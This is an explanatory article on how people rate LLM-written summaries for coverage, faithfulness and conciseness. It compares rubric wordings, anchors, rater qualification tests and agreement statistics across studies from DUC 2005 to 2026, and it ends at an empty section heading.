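# Measuring hallucination and redundancy in LLM-generated summaries with human ratings of coverage, faithfulness and conciseness

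## What the three ratings are meant to measure

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write summaries of news coverage, meetings, legal documents and patient visits. To evaluate these summaries, researchers often ask people, called raters, to compare each one with its source (the document or documents it condenses) and score it on a short numbered scale, usually from 1 to 5. Each quality that raters score separately is called a dimension.

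Coverage measures how much of the source's important content the summary contains. Faithfulness measures whether the source supports everything in the summary. Conciseness measures how free the summary is of repetition, padding and unimportant detail.

If a model's summaries average 4.6 for faithfulness and 4.3 for conciseness, we first need to know how the raters understood those terms before we can infer how often the model makes things up or how much it repeats itself. Studies often use the same term for different qualities, or different terms for the same quality.

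### Five ways a summary can fail

An LLM writes new sentences instead of copying them from the source, so its summary can include statements that the source doesn't support. Suppose a news story reports that a factory fire killed two workers on a Tuesday. A summary that puts the fire on a Wednesday contradicts the source. One that blames faulty wiring, when the story gives no cause, adds a claim that isn't in the source. One that doesn't mention the two deaths leaves out something important. A summary might also mention the fire's location in three sentences, or devote a sentence to the factory's opening hours.

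Raters should mark the summary down on faithfulness for its references to Wednesday and faulty wiring, errors that researchers call hallucination. They should mark it down on coverage for omitting the deaths, and on conciseness for repeating the location and including the opening hours. Only the repeated location is redundancy in the narrow sense, though some studies also count unimportant detail.

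None of these scores can replace another. The summary "There was a fire at a factory" is faithful and very concise, but it leaves out nearly everything in the article. A copy of the whole article would get the highest scores for coverage and faithfulness but fail as a summary. An invented detail need not lower the coverage score either. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) uses a language model to rate coverage from 1 to 5, and its instruction to the model includes the caveat that coverage "does not necessarily address factual accuracy".

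The three ratings also require different work from the rater. To judge faithfulness, the rater looks in the source for each claim in the summary, where a claim is a single statement that can be checked on its own. To judge coverage, the rater decides what matters in the source and then looks for it in the summary. Conciseness involves both repetition and padding. A rater can spot repetition by reading only the summary. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) included repetition in its rating experiments but left out questions about content, because those require access to the source. Padding is harder to judge than repetition, since a rater can't call a detail unimportant without knowing what else the source contains.

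### Contradicted, unsupported and false

Raters may treat the two kinds of hallucination differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with two vaccine stories. In the example of contradicted content, or "intrinsic" hallucination, the source reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary dates the approval to 2021. In the example of unsupported content, or "extrinsic" hallucination, the source mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the summary adds that China has started them, which the source neither confirms nor rules out.

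Unsupported content can still be true. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) give the example of a news article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The summary by BART, a 2019 system, refers to him as "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article.

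A single summary sentence can add both true and false information to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an early GPT system, which summarized an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The summary mentions "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the "2016" election. The year is correct, although it isn't in the article, but there was no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

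If a source contains a mistake, a summary can contradict the source and still be correct, and a summary that repeats the mistake deserves full marks for faithfulness. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

Older studies differ on how often unsupported content in summaries is true. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, places and numbers in 800 BART summaries of BBC articles. They found 441 that were unsupported but true and 421 that were unsupported and untrue, counting anything they could not confirm online as untrue. Maynez and colleagues, who tested earlier systems on the same collection of articles, found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Cao's team counted single names and numbers, while Maynez's team counted marked stretches of text, and neither figure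 describes a current model. Still, the Cao count shows that unsupported content can often be true, so raters need to know whether to penalise content for being unsupported or for being false.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary. Ji and colleagues report very low tolerance for them in summarization, since a reader can't verify them from the source. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring summaries in fine detail, counts as unfaithful any information that does not follow directly from the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) lets raters check general knowledge against outside references such as Wikipedia. Juncker's title would be unfaithful under the *FineSurE* definition but acceptable under the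 one Liu and colleagues use.

Liu and colleagues chose the looser rule because human writers often add background on purpose to help the reader, and a strict rule penalizes them for it. When they checked claims automatically against the source alone, human-written summaries fell below the average of five 2026 models on one of five collections, popular-science articles, but recovered once the checks drew on outside knowledge. So the definition can change which summaries score higher. Under the looser rule, however, a summary can get a 5 for faithfulness even if it is full of material from elsewhere, as long as that material is true. Someone who wants to know what a particular contract or medical record contains would probably prefer the strict rule.

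### Why researchers ask people

A Likert rating is a score that a rater chooses from a short ordered scale. Strictly, a single question of this kind is a Likert-type item, but summarization papers usually write "Likert scale". The scale usually has five points. In the US government evaluations of the 2000s, these were 1 ("Very Poor"), 2 ("Poor"), 3 ("Barely Acceptable"), 4 ("Good") and 5 ("Very Good"). Steen and Markert used seven points in their own experiments. They also surveyed 95 human evaluation studies from papers published between 2017 and 2019 and found Likert ratings in 43, more than any other method.

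Paying people to rate summaries is slow and expensive, whereas a computer can score them instantly. The standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one or more reference summaries, which people have written for comparison. But a false sentence can share many words with a true one. For the article about Zac Goldsmith, one system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London. The first name was wrong, Goldsmith didn't lead UKIP, and he had won only a nomination. The summary still scored 45.7 out of 100 for shared single words, above the system's average of about 30 over the 500 articles that Maynez and colleagues tested. An accurate summary of the article scored 66.7, so the score did reflect some difference, but it couldn't separate a false summary with many matching words from a decent one.

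*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a large collection of ratings of news summaries, provides some evidence on the other side. It compared automatic scores with experts' ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. A version of ROUGE that counts three-word sequences ranked the systems much as the experts did on faithfulness, with a tau of 0.71, but its tau for coherence was only 0.22. The agreement on faithfulness probably arose because, as Fabbri and colleagues suggest, most of these systems, published between 2017 and 2019, reused much of the article's wording, and matching long word sequences is a fair test of faithfulness when a summary is mostly copied text.

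Word overlap is a poor measure of LLM summaries because LLMs copy less and rephrase more. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a 2022 comparison in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of older specialised systems, even though GPT-3's scored far lower on automatic measures. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still list ROUGE's poor agreement with human judgment of LLM summaries as an open problem.

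Newer automatic methods use an LLM as the judge and don't need a reference summary. Human raters are still needed, because researchers decide whether to trust such a judge largely by comparing its scores with people's. Errors in the human scores can therefore carry over into the automatic methods.

### Where the dimensions come from

The practice of scoring each quality of a summary separately owes much to the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 2001. In DUC's first four years, NIST's assessors measured coverage by estimating what percentage of the information in one human-written summary also appeared in the system's summary.

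The DUC 2005 task was to answer a question from 25 to 50 newspaper articles in at most 250 words. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005* describes how assessors scored each summary from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its language: grammaticality, non-redundancy, referential clarity (whether it is clear whom "he" or "the company" refers to), focus, and structure and coherence. Non-redundancy meant no unnecessary repetition of whole sentences, of facts, or of a full name where a pronoun would do. A sixth score, responsiveness, measured how much of the content helped to answer the question.

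None of the six measured whether the summary was faithful to its sources. Dang gives no reason, but one may be that most of the systems copied sentences from the articles without rewording them. A copied sentence can mislead out of context or repeat another sentence, but it seldom contains a fact that the article lacks. Repetition was the more obvious risk when combining sentences from dozens of articles on one subject, but most systems scored well on avoiding it.

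The later Text Analysis Conference (TAC), also run by NIST, combined non-redundancy with grammar, clarity, focus and coherence in a single readability score. NIST's *TAC 2011 Guided Summarization Task Guidelines* describes the scheme. Assessors measured content by the Pyramid method, in which four people each write a summary and an assessor breaks the four texts into small facts. A fact's weight is the number of those summaries that contain it. Owczarzak and Dang's *Overview of TAC 2010 Summarization Track* gives an example in which all four writers mentioned that Soeharto was a former president of Indonesia, so that fact has a weight of 4. A system summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for a summary of average length. If a summary contains facts with weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the highest possible total is 15, it scores 7/15, or about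 0.47. A fact counts only once, even if the summary repeats it. These small facts are similar to what researchers now call key facts, which they list in advance as belonging in a good summary.

Researchers were late to start rating summaries for faithfulness. Of the 95 studies in Steen and Markert's survey, 65 evaluated content, 17 evaluated repetition and only 8 evaluated faithfulness. By then, systems were generating their own sentences, and their summaries contained made-up information.

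SummEval, published by Fabbri and colleagues in 2020, popularised four dimensions from a 2019 paper by Kryściński and others. Coherence is the quality of the sentences as a group, and fluency is the quality of each sentence. Consistency requires that the source support every statement. Relevance is the selection of important content, but raters also had to penalise redundancy and excess information under it. Hallucination therefore had its own score, while redundancy no longer had the separate score it had in 2005. A relevance score of 3 could mean that the summary missed something important, repeated itself or included excess information.

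Song and colleagues chose coverage, faithfulness and conciseness to measure the omission, hallucination and verbosity they saw in LLM summaries. They dropped fluency because modern models nearly always write fluently, and replaced coherence and relevance because they found the definitions too vague. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) adopts the same three dimensions on the grounds that coherence and relevance lack clear, measurable criteria, but Liu and colleagues keep coherence as a fourth dimension.

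### One dimension, several names

The table shows which of the names correspond, for some of them. The matches are approximate, especially for the early evaluations. The table includes SEAHORSE, a 2023 benchmark from the list that Dai and colleagues compiled, because it scores repetition and conciseness separately.

| Work | Coverage | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang (DUC 2005) | responsiveness | none | non-redundancy |
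| NIST (TAC 2011) | Pyramid score | none | part of readability |
| Fabbri and colleagues (2020) | relevance | consistency | part of relevance |
| SEAHORSE (2023) | main ideas | attribution | repetition; conciseness |
| Song and colleagues (2024) | completeness | faithfulness | conciseness |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | informativeness | faithfulness | conciseness |

Papers sometimes use different names for the same quality, but readers can translate between them. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), for instance, treats coverage and relevance as the same dimension. It is a bigger problem when one name covers different qualities. Dai and colleagues point out that SummEval's instructions for consistency also tell raters to consider whether the summary reproduces "all facts accurately". A rater who focuses on "accurately" will look for hallucination, while one who focuses on "all" may take off points for an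 omission.

Definitions of conciseness also differ. Song and colleagues define it as the share of a summary's sentences that convey at least one key fact. A three-sentence summary that states the same key fact three times in different words would therefore score 100%. Liu and colleagues instruct raters to penalise both repetition and padding, so the same summary should score near the bottom of their scale.

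## How the questions and score points are worded

Raters work from an instruction sheet that usually asks a question about each dimension and includes anchors, which describe what some of the scores mean. Two sheets can use the same word, such as "faithfulness", and still lead a careful rater to score the same summary differently.

### A full instruction sheet from 2026

Liu and colleagues published their sheet in June 2026, in a study that compared human summaries with those of five models available that spring: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources came from collections of Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles about one event, recorded conference talks, and EU legal documents in 24 languages. Each source had one human summary. Raters saw the source and six unlabeled summaries in random order, and were not told that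 a person had written one of them.

Raters score each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (the sheet's word for coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The question for informativeness is "Does the summary capture the key information from the source?" For faithfulness it is "Is every claim in the summary factually accurate?" and for conciseness it is "Does the summary avoid unnecessary repetition and verbosity?" The anchors below are slightly shortened.

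| Score | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misses most key points, or has only a small part of the main content | Several claims are wrong, or neither the source nor a credible outside reference can confirm them | Very repetitive, or full of irrelevant padding |
| 3 | Has the most important points but lacks several secondary details | Mostly accurate, with one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements | Mostly concise, with some redundant phrases or slight wordiness |
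| 5 | Has all major points and key supporting details, and omits nothing that would change the reader's understanding | Every claim is accurate, and the source or a credible outside reference supports it | Gives all essential information with no repetition, padding or off-topic content |

Scores of 2 and 4 have no description of their own. Raters use them for summaries that fall between two anchors.

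"Key information" means the points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential. Raters all take that reader's point of view, but they have no common list of essential points. For an EU regulation on food labels, one rater might imagine a lawyer and another a shopkeeper, who would need different details.

The sheet also tells raters to score each dimension independently. This is meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a summary influences the individual scores. Some definitions warn against specific mistakes, such as lowering a summary's coherence score because it is long or its conciseness score because its grammar is rough. If a summary breaks off before the end, raters score the content that is there and mark down the abrupt ending under coherence. They don't deduct points for bullet points and headings unless these make the summary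 harder to read.

Raters must also score each summary on its own merits, without letting an early one set the standard for the rest, which is hard with six summaries side by side. In the same reminder, they are asked to revisit their earlier scores if a later comparison shows that their standard has drifted, and at the end they rank all six with no ties. A score of 4 on this sheet therefore probably depends a little on the other five summaries. Fabbri and colleagues made comparison part of their design by showing raters summaries in groups of five, with the article's reference summary in every group as a common point of comparison.

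Despite the reminders about independence, one anchor mixes conciseness with coverage. The question about conciseness mentions only repetition and verbosity, but the anchor for a 5 requires "all essential information". A rater who follows the question would give the summary "There was a fire at a factory" a 5 for conciseness because it has no repetition or padding, while one who follows the anchor would score it lower because it omits the two deaths.

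### Which dimension loses the points

SummEval's raters had to penalize redundancy under relevance, but it isn't clear that they always did. One summary, by a system from 2017–2019, describes a royal guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. It mentions twice that he dropped his rifle and ends a sentence with "camera camera camera". The expert raters gave it 4.3 for relevance but 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers, hired online for small paid tasks, gave it 3.2 for consistency, although the experts found no factual fault (5.0). Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the crowd workers mistook repetition for a factual problem. That may be right, but the crowd workers gave this summary between 2.8 and 3.2 on all four dimensions, so they may just have thought it was poor.

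*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric whose dimensions overlap much more. Raters scored news summaries in Arabic, Bengali, English and Hindi for informativeness, clarity, plausibility (whether the text makes sense in its context) and faithfulness. Clarity covers both conciseness and fluency. Informativeness and faithfulness both cover completeness and correctness, and plausibility also covers correctness. A wrong date can therefore lower a summary's scores on three dimensions, and an important omission can lower them on two.

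This rubric also tells raters to apply each dimension separately, but the definitions still overlap, so a rater who follows them has to deduct for the same omission twice. Over 2,037 summaries, the average was 4.24 for informativeness and 4.21 for faithfulness. The averages could be close because the summaries were about equally good in both respects, or because the raters were partly answering the same question twice.

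Some omissions can reasonably be counted under faithfulness because they mislead the reader. For example, if an article reports that a drug shrank tumours in mice and the summary leaves out the mice, the article supports every word of the summary, but the reader is left believing something false. Alam and colleagues would take points off for faithfulness. On the sheet by Liu and colleagues, a rater could give a 5 for faithfulness and penalise the omission under informativeness.

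The trouble is that a low faithfulness score then no longer has to mean that the summary contains anything made up. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* provides some evidence of how far this can go, although its scores come from LLM judges and not from people. The paper defines both qualities by counting key points:

- Coverage is the number of the source's key points in the summary, divided by the number in the source.
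- Faithfulness is the number of the source's key points in the summary, divided by all the key points in the summary, including false ones.

If a source has four key points, and the summary contains two of them plus one false one, coverage is 2/4 and faithfulness is 2/3. A summary with one correct key point and nothing else would have perfect faithfulness. But under its instruction, the LLM judge can give a 5 for faithfulness only to summaries that include all of the article's main arguments, so a 5 also depends on coverage.

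The researchers built 370 summaries of political opinion articles from known key points, so they could calculate the true coverage and faithfulness of each. They then had seven models released in 2024 score the summaries using the faithfulness instruction. For four models, the scores correlated more strongly with true coverage than with true faithfulness. Mistral Large's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with coverage and 0.58 with faithfulness, where 1 means identical rankings.

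Some of this comes from how the researchers built the summaries, because adding a correct key point to a summary that also contains a false one raises both its coverage and its faithfulness. But the coverage instruction, whose anchors mention only coverage, produced scores that correlated with true faithfulness at just 0.19 to 0.39, so the wording of the faithfulness anchors probably explains part of it too. People might be better than these models at ignoring a badly worded anchor, but relying on that would be risky.

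Conciseness can overlap with coverage in a similar way. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, had an LLM judge score news summaries from 0 to 5, and their rubric lowers the conciseness score for excessive brevity as well as for redundancy. A summary gets a 2 if it is clearly too wordy or clearly too short, so the one-line summary of the factory fire can't earn top marks by leaving almost everything out. But a developer whose model averages 2.5 for conciseness can't tell from that number whether to make the summaries shorter or longer.

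### Checking against the source or against the world

Most of these rubrics, including SummEval's, have raters judge faithfulness by the source alone. Alam and colleagues tell raters to lower the score if a summary adds information that the source doesn't support. Jin and Syrgkanis count invented people or organisations, numbers, events, causes and quotations as unsupported. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* is slightly looser, since it also lets raters accept claims that the source "heavily implied". For example, an article reporting that a fire destroyed a factory heavily implies that production there stopped, but doesn't strictly entail it, because the factory might already have been idle.

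Liu and colleagues also allow outside references for some claims, but the definition of faithfulness and the anchor for a score of 5 differ on which ones. The definition allows outside checking only for widely accepted general knowledge that the source presupposes, while the anchor allows any claim that a credible outside reference can verify. For example, if a summary of a paper on diabetes explains that insulin lowers blood sugar, both passages allow the claim. If it adds that the lead scientist once won a prize, only the anchor does, because a paper on diabetes doesn't presuppose anything about prizes.

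The raters' instructions also don't match the models'. For four of the five collections, the researchers told the models not to introduce information absent from the source. They invited explanations of technical terms only for the scientific papers. So a model could violate its instructions by adding a true fact to a news summary, and the summary could still get a 5 for faithfulness.

Under a source-only rule, a 5 means that a reader could trace every claim back to the source. If raters may also accept support from elsewhere, a 5 means that they found some for every claim, which depends partly on how hard they looked. One rater may spend ten minutes finding a reference for an obscure claim that another marks as unverifiable after a single search. A source-only rule avoids this problem, but it penalizes helpful background that isn't in the source.

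### How many errors, and how bad

The faithfulness anchors on the 2026 sheet combine the number of errors with their severity. A score of 1 means that several claims are wrong or unverifiable, and a 3 means that one or two statements are imprecise or weakly supported. The sheet has no anchor for a single serious error in an otherwise accurate summary.

Two summaries of a report on a drug trial could both get a 3, even though only one contains an error that could frighten a patient into stopping treatment. The first gives the number of patients as "about 300" when it was 312, and says an eleven-month trial lasted a year. These small imprecisions fit the description of a 3. The second is accurate except for one sentence saying that two patients died from the drug, when the report mentions no deaths. A 1 seems wrong because the summary doesn't contain several false claims, and being "mostly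 accurate" with one bad statement points to a 3. A rater who thinks an invented death is far worse than a rounded number might give it a 2 or even a 1, but the sheet doesn't require this.

Jin and Syrgkanis pay more attention to severity. A 4 is for minor unsupported details that don't affect the main facts, while a 2 is for several unsupported claims that affect key details, such as who did what. But their score descriptions also leave out a single serious invention. It is too serious for a 4, and the descriptions of 3 and 2 both require more than one unsupported claim. Jin and Syrgkanis also record the number of unsupported claims separately, next to the score. This distinguishes a 3 with one unsupported claim from a 3 with four, but it doesn't show how serious the claims are, so an invented death counts the same as an invented middle initial.

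The anchors for coverage have the same problem, and the meaning of the middle scores varies a good deal between rubrics. For example, a summary that leaves out three of an article's ten equally important points might score differently depending on the rubric.

- *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* treats coverage as a proportion. A 3 is for about half of the main arguments and a 4 for most of them, so this summary gets a 4.
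- Jin and Syrgkanis allow at most one missing major point for a 4 and describe a 3 as having several major omissions, so it gets a 3.
- On the sheet by Liu and colleagues, a 3 excuses missing secondary details but not missing major points. A strict rater would give it a 2.

A proportion is easier to apply consistently, but it doesn't account for how important each point is. The first rubric would still give a 4 if the three missing points, out of ten, included the article's main conclusion.

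More anchors don't necessarily solve this. Alam and colleagues describe all five scores, including 2 and 4, but some of the descriptions differ mainly in degree. For faithfulness, a 2 means the summary has much misleading or missing content, and a 3 means it has errors, omissions or partial misrepresentation. Raters still have to decide how much misleading or missing content counts as "much".

### One notice, four summaries

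A very short source makes these differences easier to see. Suppose a library puts up this notice:

> The library closes on 3 March for roof repairs and reopens in June. Until then, please return books at the town hall.

Four models summarize it:

- **A (omits the reopening):** "The library closes on 3 March for roof repairs. Return books at the town hall."
- **B (adds a cause):** "The library closes on 3 March for roof repairs after storm damage and reopens in June. Return books at the town hall."
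- **C (states the closure twice):** "The library closes on 3 March for roof repairs. From 3 March, the library will not be open. It reopens in June. Return books at the town hall."
- **D (adds a true fact):** "The library, which opened in 1962, closes on 3 March for roof repairs and reopens in June. Return books at the town hall."

The rater confirms the 1962 date on the town's website but finds nothing about a storm. The table shows how one rater might reasonably score the summaries under two of the rubrics. For Alam and colleagues, it lists clarity instead of conciseness because their rubric includes conciseness under clarity.

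| Summary | Liu and colleagues: informativeness | Liu and colleagues: faithfulness | Liu and colleagues: conciseness | Alam and colleagues: informativeness | Alam and colleagues: faithfulness | Alam and colleagues: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits the reopening | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B: adds "after storm damage" | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C: states the closure twice | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
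| D: adds the opening year | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Summary A leaves out something that a library user needs to know. On the 2026 sheet, it loses points only for informativeness, unless the rater takes the conciseness anchor literally and removes a point there too. On a literal reading of the multilingual rubric, the omission lowers the score for faithfulness more than the score for informativeness. The summary still has most of the key points, which matches the description of a 4 for informativeness, but a 4 for faithfulness allows no major omissions, so its faithfulness score is 3.

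Summary B gets a 3 on the 2026 sheet because the storm counts as one weakly supported statement. It gets a 4 on the multilingual rubric, where that score is for summaries that represent the main points accurately and have no major errors, since the storm is a minor error. The storm also lowers the informativeness score by a point, because that score includes correctness.

Summary C's scores differ least. Its repetition lowers the score by two points when conciseness is scored separately, but by only one under clarity, because the text is easy to read and a 4 requires only reasonable conciseness.

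A rater who follows the anchor on the 2026 sheet gives Summary D a 5 for faithfulness, because the website confirms the year. A rater who follows the definition could give it a 3 or 4, because a notice about roof repairs doesn't presuppose when the library opened. The summary does lose a point for conciseness on this sheet, because the year is off-topic. On the multilingual rubric, it loses a point for faithfulness because the notice doesn't contain the year.

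Another careful rater could move many of these scores up or down by one. Still, the two faithfulness columns rank summaries A and B in opposite orders. On the 2026 sheet, a model that always left something out would score 5 for faithfulness, and a model that always made something up would score 3. On the multilingual rubric, the first model would score 3 and the second would score 4.

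## How raters are chosen and trained

Even well-written instructions don't help if raters skim them, so researchers usually test people before hiring them, and some keep checking their work throughout the task. These checks remove careless work, but they also tend to remove people who disagree with everyone else, which makes agreement among the remaining raters hard to interpret.

### Who can apply

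Many studies hire crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where researchers can filter workers by country, language and approval rate (the share of a worker's earlier tasks that clients accepted). For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues required at least 10,000 accepted tasks, an approval rate of 97% and a location in the US, the UK or Australia. Liu and colleagues used Prolific for their 2026 comparison of human and model summaries and accepted an approval rate of 85%, but also asked for an undergraduate education and an advanced or native command of the language.

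A high approval rate doesn't make someone a good rater. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, hired Mechanical Turk workers for the InstruSum benchmark. All the candidates had approval rates of at least 99%, but only about 5% passed the qualification tests. Workers compared five summaries of a long BBC article, four by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time and one edited by a person. Each summary answered a specific request, such as a timeline of one man's experiences. One task took about half an hour, and most crowd work is probably much easier.

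Researchers use "expert" loosely. SummEval's three experts had written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in a senior thesis. The five experts in the 2026 study all had doctorates in fields that matched the sources, such as EU law or Chinese literature. This difference could affect coverage scores in particular. A specialist in EU law would probably notice if a summary left out the date a regulation takes effect. A summarization researcher knows the rating categories better but may not know which parts of the regulation matter.

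### Training and the qualification test

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, trained 200 Mechanical Turk workers before testing them. The workers read a definition of each quality with good and bad examples, studied some fully rated summaries, and then had to explain the task in their own words. For the test, they read three documents, each with one summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether it was faithful, repeated anything or captured the most important information. The researchers compared the answers with their own.

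Only 26 of the 200 passed, with at most one mistake each. Another 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the questions and choose particular answers. The remaining 112 passed the check but made at least two mistakes, so inattention accounts for only about a third of the failures. These 112 may have misunderstood the questions, or they may have had a different but reasonable opinion about which information was most important. Zhang and colleagues then offered the 26 about an hour of rating to see who would last, and 12 finished. The search cost $514, or about $43 for each worker they kept.

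The 2026 study tested candidates on a larger set of summaries. For each of the five collections, one expert scored the summaries of 20 sources on all four dimensions. Candidates scored the same summaries, and Liu and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between each candidate's scores and the expert's. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Candidates needed a correlation of at least 0.65 on every dimension to be accepted. Of the 787 candidates, 167 (21%) were accepted.

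A correlation doesn't show how strict a rater is. Suppose the expert gives four summaries 5, 4, 4 and 3 for faithfulness, and a candidate gives them 3, 2, 2 and 1. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the candidate is always two points lower. By the study's anchors, the expert's 3 means the last summary is mostly accurate, while the candidate's 1 means several of its claims are wrong. Liu and colleagues also ran calibration rounds, in which raters practise using the scale before the main task, and these may have narrowed such differences.

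A bigger problem is that only one expert set the standard for each collection. Experts often disagree, so a different expert might have admitted different raters. The expert for EU law covered a collection in 24 languages and was allowed to use translation tools.

A more lenient test can exclude careless raters without requiring the rest to share an expert's taste. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, asked German-speaking crowd workers to score four summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers had already judged two of them very good and two very bad. An exact match earned four points, with one point deducted for each point of difference, and the pass mark was 10 out of 16. Anyone who gave any single score to all four summaries would get 8 and fail, while someone who was one point out on every summary would get 12 and pass. Of 150 candidates,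 98 passed.

### Attention checks

A rater who passes a test may still become careless, so researchers also plant items with an obvious answer among the real ones. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood did this in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where raters checked hotel highlights, short LLM-written texts that advertise a hotel's features. Raters marked any words that contradicted the hotel's description, added something it didn't mention or took part of it out of context. In one attention check, the highlight listed views across the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai.

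Only 24% of the 124 crowd workers passed both attention checks they received. Schmidtová and colleagues had taken most of the usual precautions. They ran three pilot studies, hired native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, and paid £8 an hour, with a bonus of £4.60 an hour for anyone who passed. The workers often marked errors that weren't there. When people who knew the hotel business examined 60 of the marks, they found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse for longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the description marked it as unsupported, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

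This is a serious problem for faithfulness ratings, because a rater who stops looking too soon makes a model appear to hallucinate more than it does. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers aren't suitable for tasks that combine long inputs with subjective judgments. That may be too broad. In earlier data on the same kind of highlights, raters only had to say whether a highlight contained an error and of which kind, and about two-thirds passed the single attention check. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from asking people to mark the exact words.

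The pass rates from these studies aren't comparable because the checks test different things. Zhang and colleagues' check, which 69% of workers passed, tested whether people had read an instruction. The Hudson River check requires a rater to do the actual task on an easy example. The second kind of check is more informative, but failing it doesn't prove that the rater was careless.

Attention checks also can't reveal whether a rater has used a chatbot to do the work. In the hotel study, the language models Gemma3 and o3-mini passed the check that most people failed. The 2026 instruction sheet forbids raters to use any AI tool, but this is hard to enforce when people work from home. If several raters used the same chatbot anyway, their scores would probably agree very well.

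### Agreement that comes from selection

Liu and colleagues kept checking their raters during the main task. They showed 5% of the samples twice to see whether each rater gave the same scores both times. After every 20 samples, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If it was below 0.70, they sent reminders. They also excluded the ratings of anyone whose correlation with the other raters fell below 0.60.

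The study then reports alphas from 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the dimension and the collection. They range from 0.70 to 0.76 for conciseness and from 0.72 to 0.78 for faithfulness. These are good figures for summary ratings, but they are partly a result of the procedure.

The effect starts with the qualification test. Suppose two people's scores each correlate at 0.65 with the expert's and have nothing else in common. Their scores will correlate with each other at 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, because both resemble the expert's. Candidates who scored well above the minimum will agree more closely. The 0.60 rule then removes anyone who drifts away from the group, and the researchers calculate the final alphas from the remaining ratings. If a careful rater consistently penalized padding more than the others did, and this brought the correlation below 0.60, the researchers would remove that rater's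 scores and alpha would go up.

Real agreement must also have contributed, because neither cut-off guarantees an alpha of 0.70. But the published alphas cover only the raters who remained. To know how much ordinary educated readers agree about faithfulness or conciseness, we would need the alphas for everyone who took the qualification test, or at least everyone who started the main task.

Zhang and colleagues show how much agreement can rise when researchers discard some workers' ratings and leave the rest unchanged. They asked 276 unscreened workers to compare summaries with a reference summary and score how much information the two shared. Alpha was 0.08. They then used MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the ratings themselves. Keeping the top 19% of workers raised alpha to 0.38, keeping 16% raised it to 0.47, and keeping 8% raised it to 0.75 but left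 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings.

The workers who had passed Zhang's training and tests reached an alpha of 0.53 on this task, so screening clearly improved agreement compared with hiring anyone. But it isn't clear that it made the ratings more correct. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' rank correlation with expert judgments was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so they might match the experts fairly well or not at all.

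Rushed work and inconsistent scores are better reasons to remove a rater than disagreement with other raters. One of Zhang's workers passed the qualification test but submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the article. Removing this worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45, and the decision didn't depend on the worker's scores. Duplicate items can provide similar evidence. If a rater gives the same summary a 2 and later a 5, at least one of the scores is unreliable, regardless of how others rated it. A rater who gives it a 2 both times while others give it a 4 may have a different standard.

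Strict admission doesn't always lead to high agreement either. The InstruSum researchers admitted a much smaller share of candidates than the 2026 study did, talked with their raters throughout, and spot-checked every batch. Agreement was too low in an early version with a Likert scale, so they had raters rank the summaries instead. Even then, alpha was only 0.26 for overall quality and 0.02 for factual consistency. Yet when the researchers checked the factual annotations themselves, they found 88.4% accurate. Alpha can be very low even if most individual judgments are right when errors are rare and often subtle, as the factual errors were here.

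### SummEval's crowd workers and experts

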